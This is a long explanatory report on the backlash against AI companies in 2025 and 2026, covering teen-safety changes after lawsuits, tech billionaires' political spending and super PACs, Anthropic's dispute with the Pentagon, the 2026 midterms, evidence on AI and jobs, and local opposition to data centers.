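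OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls do not help teenagers whose parents do not know about their accounts, so in January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from their behavior and apply stricter rules to anyone who seemed to be under 18. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to give up some privacy to prove their age, for example by submitting a selfie. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, on a test that the company wrote itself and deliberately made difficult.

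Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built controls for parents. The lawsuits probably hastened these changes, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies at the time. The changes may also matter in court, because California allows evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence. This gives the Raines another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a product.

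Some users did not want the protection. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. Many of them protested, and some described the withdrawal as losing a friend or partner.

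## The wealth and political influence of AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI blamed specific products for their injuries. A broader complaint, that a few companies and their owners have too much power, became prominent in January 2025. Five days before leaving office, President Joe Biden warned in his farewell address of an "oligarchy" of the very rich and a "tech-industrial complex", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biden warns in farewell address that ‘oligarchy’ of ultra-rich threatens U.S. democracy* (2025).

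People who object to the wealth and political influence of AI companies usually mean that the gains from AI go to a few, that the companies shape the rules meant to bind them, and that nobody asked the public whether it wanted the technology. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a company can make its owners rich without influencing its regulators. Together, the claims make up what the journalist Jasmine Sun calls AI populism. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) quotes her as saying that populists see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted".

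### The inauguration and Musk's government role

On January 20, 2025, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos sat just behind Donald Trump's family as he took the oath of office. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025) reported that they sat closer than his Cabinet nominees. Such seats usually go to relatives, former presidents and other honored guests, according to Newsday (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote of the seating, "That says it all," in a post quoted in *Tech billionaires take center stage at Trump inauguration* (2025). Amazon, Google, Meta and Sam Altman had each given $1 million to the inaugural fund.

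Technology executives' good seats at Trump's inauguration are evidence that they had access to him, but not that they influenced policy. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same day, ending a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. But the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, months before the companies' donations. Trump's choice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to oversee AI policy is better evidence that the industry influenced the rules.

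Musk is the clearest case of wealth turned into public power. He spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) from January to May 2025. His team canceled contracts, pushed out tens of thousands of federal workers and helped close the foreign aid agency, USAID. He held neither an elected office nor a Senate-confirmed post, and his rocket company had billions of dollars in federal contracts at the time. But his position depended on Trump's support, and the two men quarreled publicly within days of his departure.

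### Tesla Takedown and the attacks on Tesla property

Musk was not an elected official, so his opponents put pressure on him through Tesla. In February 2025, activists started Tesla Takedown, a campaign that urged people to sell their Tesla cars and shares and picket the company's showrooms. Protests spread across the United States and to Europe. The protesters mainly objected to DOGE, not AI, though some of the same activists later turned against AI companies.

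Other people attacked Tesla property. They threw Molotov cocktails at a dealership in Salem, Oregon, burned charging stations near Charleston, South Carolina, and set fire to cars at a repair center in Las Vegas, where someone painted "Resist" on the building. By late March the FBI had counted incidents in at least nine states. Someone also published a map with the names and addresses of Tesla owners. Attorney General Pam Bondi called the attacks domestic terrorism. Tesla Takedown's organizers condemned the vandalism and kept picketing.

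Tesla's deliveries fell 13% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, and its profit fell 71%. In April, Musk announced that he would spend much less time on DOGE. The campaign's supporters took credit, but Tesla was also retooling its factories for a new version of its best-selling car, and Musk's temporary appointment limited him to 130 working days a year. Economists at Yale later estimated that his political activity had reduced Tesla's American sales by more than a million between October 2022 and April 2025. Most of that period came before the first picket, so Tesla had evidently lost many of those sales before the campaign began. It is even harder to attribute any effect to the arson, which gave Trump and Bondi a reason to defend the company.

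### Who gains from AI

J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, writes that the benefits "only flow upward to billionaires while communities absorb the costs". Ownership figures partly support this. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held about 32% of household wealth in late 2025, and that the richest tenth owned nearly nine-tenths of the shares. When investors bid up AI companies, most of the increase therefore goes to people who were already rich. But AI has added to an older trend. The top 1% held about 23% of household wealth in 1989, and most of the rise since then came before ChatGPT existed.

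"Only" is also too strong, because users benefit. Altman and other executives often point out that anyone can use a leading chatbot for free, or pay about $20 a month for a better version. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of this benefit by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million users, many times what the companies earned from those users in 2024. The estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical, and it leaves out harm to people who don't use the products, such as an illustrator who loses commissions. Still, a large part of the gain seems to have gone to ordinary users.

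The companies also reply that they compete too hard for any of them to dominate. Falling prices support this claim. According to Stanford's AI Index, the cost of using a model as capable as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Several companies make models of similar quality, and Chinese developers give theirs away. Competition is weaker among suppliers. Most of the laboratories depend on Nvidia's chips and on data centers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may still make money for some of the same large companies.

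### The industry's super PACs

In August 2025, backers of AI companies began to fund super PACs, which made it much easier to check the claim that these companies shape their own rules. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network that would support politicians friendly to AI in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its goal is a single national framework that would override stricter state laws.

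The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which the technology writer Molly White compiles from federal filings, lists these donations and a total of $80.8 million raised. By April 2026 the network had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The affiliates include a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, which may explain some of the difference.

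A second network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to a nonprofit affiliated with the network, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (KERA News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from going toward elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Meta and Google have concentrated on the states. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and both companies back another that works on California's legislative races (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

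The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of this, all against him. Bores lost in June 2026, though the side supporting him had spent more. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore did not gain an ally by defeating Bores, but it may have mainly wanted to frighten other legislators. That motive would make sense even if Lasher voted exactly as Bores would have.

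Voters often could not tell that AI money was behind an advertisement. In Texas, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups targeting Democratic voters promised to fight Trump and rarely referred to their industries (Fortune, 2026). The donors evidently believed that openly promoting AI would lose votes.

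By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted. A record like this exaggerates the money's effect on elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and raises the committees' success rate. Leading the Future copied its structure from the largest of those committees, Fairshake, and shares a strategist with it.

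The industry usually argues for lighter rules by saying that differing state laws would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Chinese laboratories are serious competitors, and complying with fifty different laws would be expensive. But the RAISE Act mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which should not slow them much. China also regulates its own AI companies, for example by making them register chatbots with the government and label AI-generated content. Competition with China is a reason to avoid badly written rules, but it has little bearing on who should pay for elections.

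### Military contracts and the boycott of OpenAI

In February 2026 the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, which suggests that AI companies had limited influence over their regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might sabotage.

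Both sides could claim to be defending the public against unaccountable power. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate to the armed forces of an elected government. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, and it remained in effect in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

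Hours after Trump's order, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but critics thought it had taken advantage of a rival's punishment. Altman conceded within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. Protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and many people joined QuitGPT, a boycott that had begun a few weeks earlier, partly in response to the Brockmans' $25 million donation to Trump's super PAC.

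The analytics firm Sensor Tower reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. QuitGPT's organizers counted more than a million participants, including people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. The boycott embarrassed OpenAI and probably hastened the new contract wording, but it did not end the contract or do the company obvious financial damage.

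Protests over military work soon reached Anthropic. On July 16, Tesla Takedown and another group, Stop the Money Pipeline, laid body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters beside a banner with the names of children killed when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. Dellinger (2026) writes in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* that the groups planned similar displays at Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla, and that the military had reportedly used Anthropic's model to identify targets in its first strikes on Iran. The Pentagon had not yet released its findings about the school, so the protesters could not know whether AI had played a part in that strike. They objected to the companies working for the military at all, an objection that Anthropic's two restrictions did not address.

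### The November 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races during the 2026 campaign, by White's count. Most of the money went into the primaries. As anger over data centers and jobs grew, the super PACs pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

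The results on November 3 suggest he was right. Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than on any other candidate in the general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles lost to a challenger from the left who had attacked him for accepting the network's help. Industry-backed candidates in safe seats mostly won, but they would have won without the money.

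*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups spent $74.7 million on those nine losses. About $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is a poor measure of AI's unpopularity. White also counts Public First as an AI group, and it had some successes. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent who lost to a supporter of AI safety rules.

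Musk lost more than any of these groups. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that he had given Republicans $445.6 million by mid-October, and *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) puts the final sum at $474 million. No donor had ever spent so much on one election. More than $200 million went to help Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. His opponent, James Talarico, told voters that the seat "doesn't belong to Elon Musk" and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. The defeat shows that heavy spending by one donor does not guarantee a Senate seat. It is weaker evidence that Musk's money backfired, because Republicans lost across the country, including in races he had ignored.

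How much AI itself influenced the vote is disputed. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, and voters rejected data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that over half of voters told exit pollsters data centers had been a major factor in their choice, although other issues mattered more to them. But Adam Kovacevich, who heads an industry lobbying group, noted that AI and data centers ranked lowest of the five issues in one exit poll. In an NBC survey before the election, only 3% of voters called data centers the country's most important issue.

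Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, which counts against its own thesis. It suggests that Democrats had little to gain from the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Campaigns may also have reserved these advertisements for districts that were already hard for Democrats to win. Neither explanation rules out that the advertisements failed. Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) concedes that prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party would all have helped Democrats anyway. AI probably added to the Democrats' margin in some places, but it is unlikely to have decided who controls Congress.

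### Whether anyone asked the public

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger at "the inescapability of AI systems that no one asked for". But hundreds of millions of people chose to use chatbots, and governments do not hold referendums on new products such as the smartphone.

This answer works for people who choose to download ChatGPT, but not for those affected by AI products they didn't choose, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered or employees whose managers require them to use AI. It is weakest on extinction, because customers cannot consent to a risk on everyone else's behalf. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said in his victory speech that "the titans of Silicon Valley" were warning of human extinction even as they "dig bunkers for themselves".

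The public has had more say since 2025 than the complaint implies. New York and California passed AI safety laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state regulation. The midterms gave voters another chance to object. Voters still have no direct say over whether the laboratories should build more powerful systems.

### Remedies on the left and the right

The Senate vote was lopsided because much of the right distrusts AI companies as deeply as the left does. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, accuses technology billionaires of wanting "techno-feudalism", and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calls AI a threat to working people and families. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont makes much the same accusation from the left. In the 2026 exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

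The two camps agree less about what to do. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centers, and Sanders also wants to give employees a share of ownership and tax companies that replace workers with machines. Anti-monopoly advocates, most of them on the left, would rather limit the largest companies' control of chips and computing. Populists on the right generally oppose new taxes on wealth. They focus more on protecting children, defending the states' power to regulate, and letting people sue. These proposals attract Democrats too. Hawley has introduced one bill with Senator Dick Durbin to make AI companies liable for defective products and another with Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep companion chatbots away from minors.

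Even in liberal California, a measure for a 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion appeared headed for defeat on the same day that voters elsewhere were rejecting data centers, Curi reported. Technology executives had paid for much of the campaign against the tax, but the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it. Some voters who resent billionaires' influence may also worry that the tax would make billionaires leave the state.

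In April 2026 OpenAI itself proposed a form of redistribution, a public wealth fund through which all Americans would share in the growth that AI produces. The New Republic contrasts this with Brockman's donations and with OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, which Anthropic opposed, that would shield the company from liability for large-scale harm. If Congress created the fund, it would address the complaint about money but leave the same executives in charge of the technology, which Bannon and Sanders both object to.

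## Fear of losing work to AI, 2025 to 2026

AI executives had been warning of mass job losses for almost a year when OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, an idea that appeals most to people who expect to lose their wages. In the best-known warning, Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was just over 4% at the time.

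Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. People who repeat it often drop its qualifications. Even SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by Stanford economists, describes the forecast as the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment, leaving out "entry-level".

Other company heads made similar claims. Sam Altman said customer support would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Jim Farley of Ford said in June 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, and Andy Jassy told Amazon's employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and expected AI to create many jobs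 too. Huang's incentive to reassure the public is as strong as the other executives' incentive to impress investors.

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. By May he was more hopeful, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. But in June he wrote that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." Lichtenberg (2026) traces these shifts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

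If AI lets each worker produce ten times as much, everyone keeps a job only if demand for the work also grows tenfold. If demand grows fivefold, half the workers lose their jobs. Amodei acknowledged that employers could use AI either to cut staff or to do more with the people they have, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei also wrote in his June essay that "we should do everything we can to minimise or prevent" mass unemployment (Business Today, 2026). He called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. The same week, Anthropic published policy proposals that included a tax it would have to pay (Huamani, 2026).

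A month later Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and it had not risen faster among people whose tasks Claude is often used to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In September the company's economists released a model of the American economy with three scenarios. The mildest treats AI as about as important as the internet. In the most extreme, unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030, near the bottom of Amodei's range. The economists gave no probabilities but thought the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

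Workers who believe Amodei's warnings have reason to resent him, since he is building the technology he warns about. He and Altman usually answer that others would build it anyway, as they also say about the risk of extinction, and add that a warning gives governments time to prepare. Some people resent the tone of the forecasts more than their content. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told the technology newsletter Platformer that American workers "don't deserve to be written off by their former employer". She also thinks the country is badly unprepared for mass unemployment and should plan for it.

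### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use data from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of their tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up. Then, for each age group, they compare how employment has changed in more and less exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

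*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Its update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), uses a simpler measure and puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap. Employers appear to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them.

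Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the less exposed ones grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were therefore about 89 in the first and 110 in the second by the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The 19% gap includes growth in the less exposed occupations as well as job losses in the more exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

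The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR cites two papers finding that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall during those eight months. The models of 2022 also could not do much office work. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added controls for such factors, the decline for entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, when the models were much better and more companies used them. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. But it shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

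*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tests the pattern on public data. It measures how much employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. By late 2025, the relative decline was about 16%. The same calculation gives declines of 15% and 18% for the periods during and after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before generative AI existed.

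Young people evidently lose ground in these industries whenever employers stop hiring, whatever the reason. But there was no recession after 2022, and the recent gap is large compared with those in other periods without a recession. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but this time their employment held up. Given both facts, AI may be part of the cause. The size of the gap is less certain, because a second source, a monthly household survey, puts it at about 12%, or 2% when the data are weighted differently.

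Unemployment figures look more reassuring. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. An earlier Anthropic study reported that a doubling of unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter would be easy to detect and had not happened, according to Fortune (2026). These figures can be correct even if AI is keeping graduates out of work, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job. A new graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment among all recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

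The effect is clearest among freelancers, who have no employer to keep them on when demand falls. In one study reviewed by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writers on one online platform were earning 5.2% less a month within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

### White-collar jobs that never existed

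A layoff is easier to trace than a decision not to replace someone who retires, because a layoff has a date, a stated reason and a person who can complain about it. The graduate who would have taken the retiree's job never learns that it might have existed. Even the manager may not know whether AI was the reason, if the budget was tight, sales were slow and the remaining staff had started using Claude.

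Economists therefore have to compare the actual number of jobs with a counterfactual, an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. Such an estimate is easy to make when a shock is large and sudden. Economists at Anthropic point out that nobody needed sophisticated statistics to see what the pandemic did to employment in 2020. The estimate is harder to make for AI, which companies have adopted gradually while much else was changing.

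In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It had about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

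White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million. It is now about 1.5 million below its expected path, and more than half of that gap, about 800,000 jobs, comes from growth that did not happen.

The total depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, because a small error adds up over nearly seven years. An aging population, for example, might have slowed growth even without AI. If growth had been half a percentage point a year lower than before the pandemic, the expected number of jobs would be about 32.3 million and the shortfall about 400,000. If it had been 0.7 points lower, there would be no shortfall. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes since 2019. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and a decline measured from April 2023 starts close to the top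 of that boom.

Comparing industries over the same period gives better evidence of AI's effect on hiring. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. Interest rates could still explain some of this difference, since technology companies use a lot of AI and depend heavily on cheap borrowing.

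### Call centers

Customer support is a good test of the forecasts because Altman named it and chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened before in data going back to 2009. The decline started in rich countries.

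Revelio compared call center employment with other office work in middle-income countries. The two used to grow at about the same rate, but since ChatGPT's release call center employment has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown cannot be the reason. The timing fits AI well, though companies also had other ways to reduce phone calls, such as better apps and websites. Only 10.8% of call center workers who moved to another job reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

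The Philippines, where many American companies send this work, is an exception. Its contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that employers can trade labor across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. That would fit a decline that began in rich countries, with American agents losing jobs to Filipino workers who use AI. Even so, the Philippine industry might have hired more people without AI. Its trade association has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million.

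A 5.3% decline in almost three years is a real loss for the people concerned, but it is a long way from "totally gone".

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some employers say openly that AI has replaced their staff. In 2025 American companies gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 announced job cuts, less than 5% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By June 2026, AI had become the leading reason employers gave for job cuts.

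Executives' claims that AI has replaced workers are poor evidence of what AI can do, because a chief executive who credits AI for job cuts sounds more capable than one who admits to having hired too many people. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey cut more than 4,000 of about 10,000 jobs at the payments company Block and credited AI tools. But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees in 2019 and had grown greatly during the pandemic. Amazon mentioned AI when it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025. Within days, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now", and blamed layers of management. The Swedish lender Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, but it started hiring people again in 2025 because the quality of service had suffered.

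Altman accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs in February 2026, and a month later Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for firms that were badly overstaffed. Both men would rather the public did not blame AI for unemployment, but SIEPR reports that labor economists also doubt that AI explains the layoffs. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. Human resources executives say they see the effect more in companies merging roles and avoiding new hires.

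Companies have also cut staff to free up cash for investment in AI. Those employees lost their jobs because of AI, although it may not be doing any of their work. They have at least as much reason to be angry as workers whom companies replaced with chatbots.

### Boos, union contracts and refusal

People voiced this fear most loudly at the graduation ceremonies of May 2026. On May 8, graduates in the arts, humanities and communication at the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, when she called AI the next industrial revolution. She asked, "What happened?" About a week later, students at the University of Arizona repeatedly jeered Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as he told about 10,000 graduates that AI would touch every profession. He said he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating". Scott Borchetta, a music executive,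 told graduates to "deal with it" when they jeered his remarks about AI at Middle Tennessee State University.

*The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) describes these scenes and includes interviews with some of the students. Sami Wargo, who booed an Adobe executive at Marquette University in Milwaukee, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the employers advertised for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. Olivia Malone, who heard Schmidt in Arizona, was going to law school and complained mainly of hypocrisy, because the university punished students for using AI and then invited someone to promote it. Others in the crowd shouted about Schmidt's name appearing in the Jeffrey Epstein files, which is not itself evidence of wrongdoing.

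At Glendale Community College near Phoenix, an AI system read out the wrong names as students crossed the stage and skipped others, and the audience booed when the president explained why, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Audiences at these ceremonies booed over several other complaints as well as fear about jobs.

Unions have made more specific demands. Most, like Hollywood's writers in 2023, have asked for control over how employers use AI rather than a ban. Video game performers, who struck from July 2024 to June 2025, won rules on consent and disclosure when a studio makes a digital copy of them. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news outlet Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI features without the required notice and human oversight. The Communications Workers of America supports a bill in Congress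 that would let callers ask to speak to a person in the United States. California's unions backed a state bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so most have no union contract through which to make such demands.

Some employees refuse to use AI tools at work. In a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy. The word is misleading because it covered declining to use an AI tool. People also refuse for reasons unrelated to job security, such as mistakes in the output. Refusing can get employees fired. Brian Armstrong, the CEO of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying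 the company's AI tools within days of being told to.

### Whether exposed workers are more hostile

The available surveys mostly suggest that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are less hostile to it than other workers, which is evidence against fear of losing work being the main cause of hostility. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 32% of workers in information and technology, one of the most exposed sectors, expected AI to help them personally more than it hurt them, while 11% expected the opposite. In an October 2024 Pew survey, lower- and middle-income workers were more likely than well-paid ones to expect AI to reduce their own job opportunities, although the best-paid jobs tend to be more exposed.

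One reason is that exposure includes both AI helping workers and AI replacing them. A programmer who works twice as fast with Claude may get a raise or an easier week. An illustrator gains nothing when a former client makes pictures with Midjourney, and may believe that the software was trained on her work. Illustrators and programmers both score high on measures of exposure, but artists were among the first to sue AI companies. Hostility probably depends more on who benefits than on how much of a job AI can do.

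The Pew surveys also came before most of the evidence about young workers. Students fit less well with the idea that familiarity makes people friendlier to AI. About 70% of them told Harvard's Institute of Politics in 2025 that AI threatened their job prospects, yet many use it constantly. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* that students' anger at AI has not stopped them from using it to cheat on exams. They may feel they have no choice if their classmates and future competitors use it too.

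People who come to believe that machines threaten their jobs do not necessarily change their politics. In three experiments described in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about the effects of automation. The workers became convinced that jobs were at risk but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. But Zhang ran the experiments before ChatGPT existed and did not test whether the information made people angrier at technology companies.

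## Local opposition to data centers, 2025 to 2026

A company that wants to build a data center usually needs permission, often from a town council or county board that the neighbors elect. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains that local governments have a lot of authority over these approvals and can ban data centers outright. Releasing a chatbot requires no permit, so an office worker who fears that AI will take her job has no local official to persuade. Data centers are also hard to miss. A large one can cover hundreds of acres and use as much electricity as a city.

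Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* (2026) calls data centers "a stand-in for broader anger at an AI future" that many Americans don't want. A petition against one Tennessee project supports this view. It collected more than 500,000 signatures in the spring of 2026, presumably mostly from people who live far from the site.

Many opponents would probably fight any large industrial project next door. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early count of the opposition by Data Center Watch, found that opponents commonly complained about utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Local governments had also used the same legal tools against other development. *Moratorium Nation*, by the legal scholar Michael Bommarito (2026), counts local pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage alongside those on data centers.

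### Electricity bills

Data centers used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to *Pausing Progress?*, an article from ACEC, a trade association of engineering firms. Residents worry that they will pay for the power plants and lines that data centers need. "It doesn't go to the developer," one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of the cost of such improvements (Fortune, 2026).

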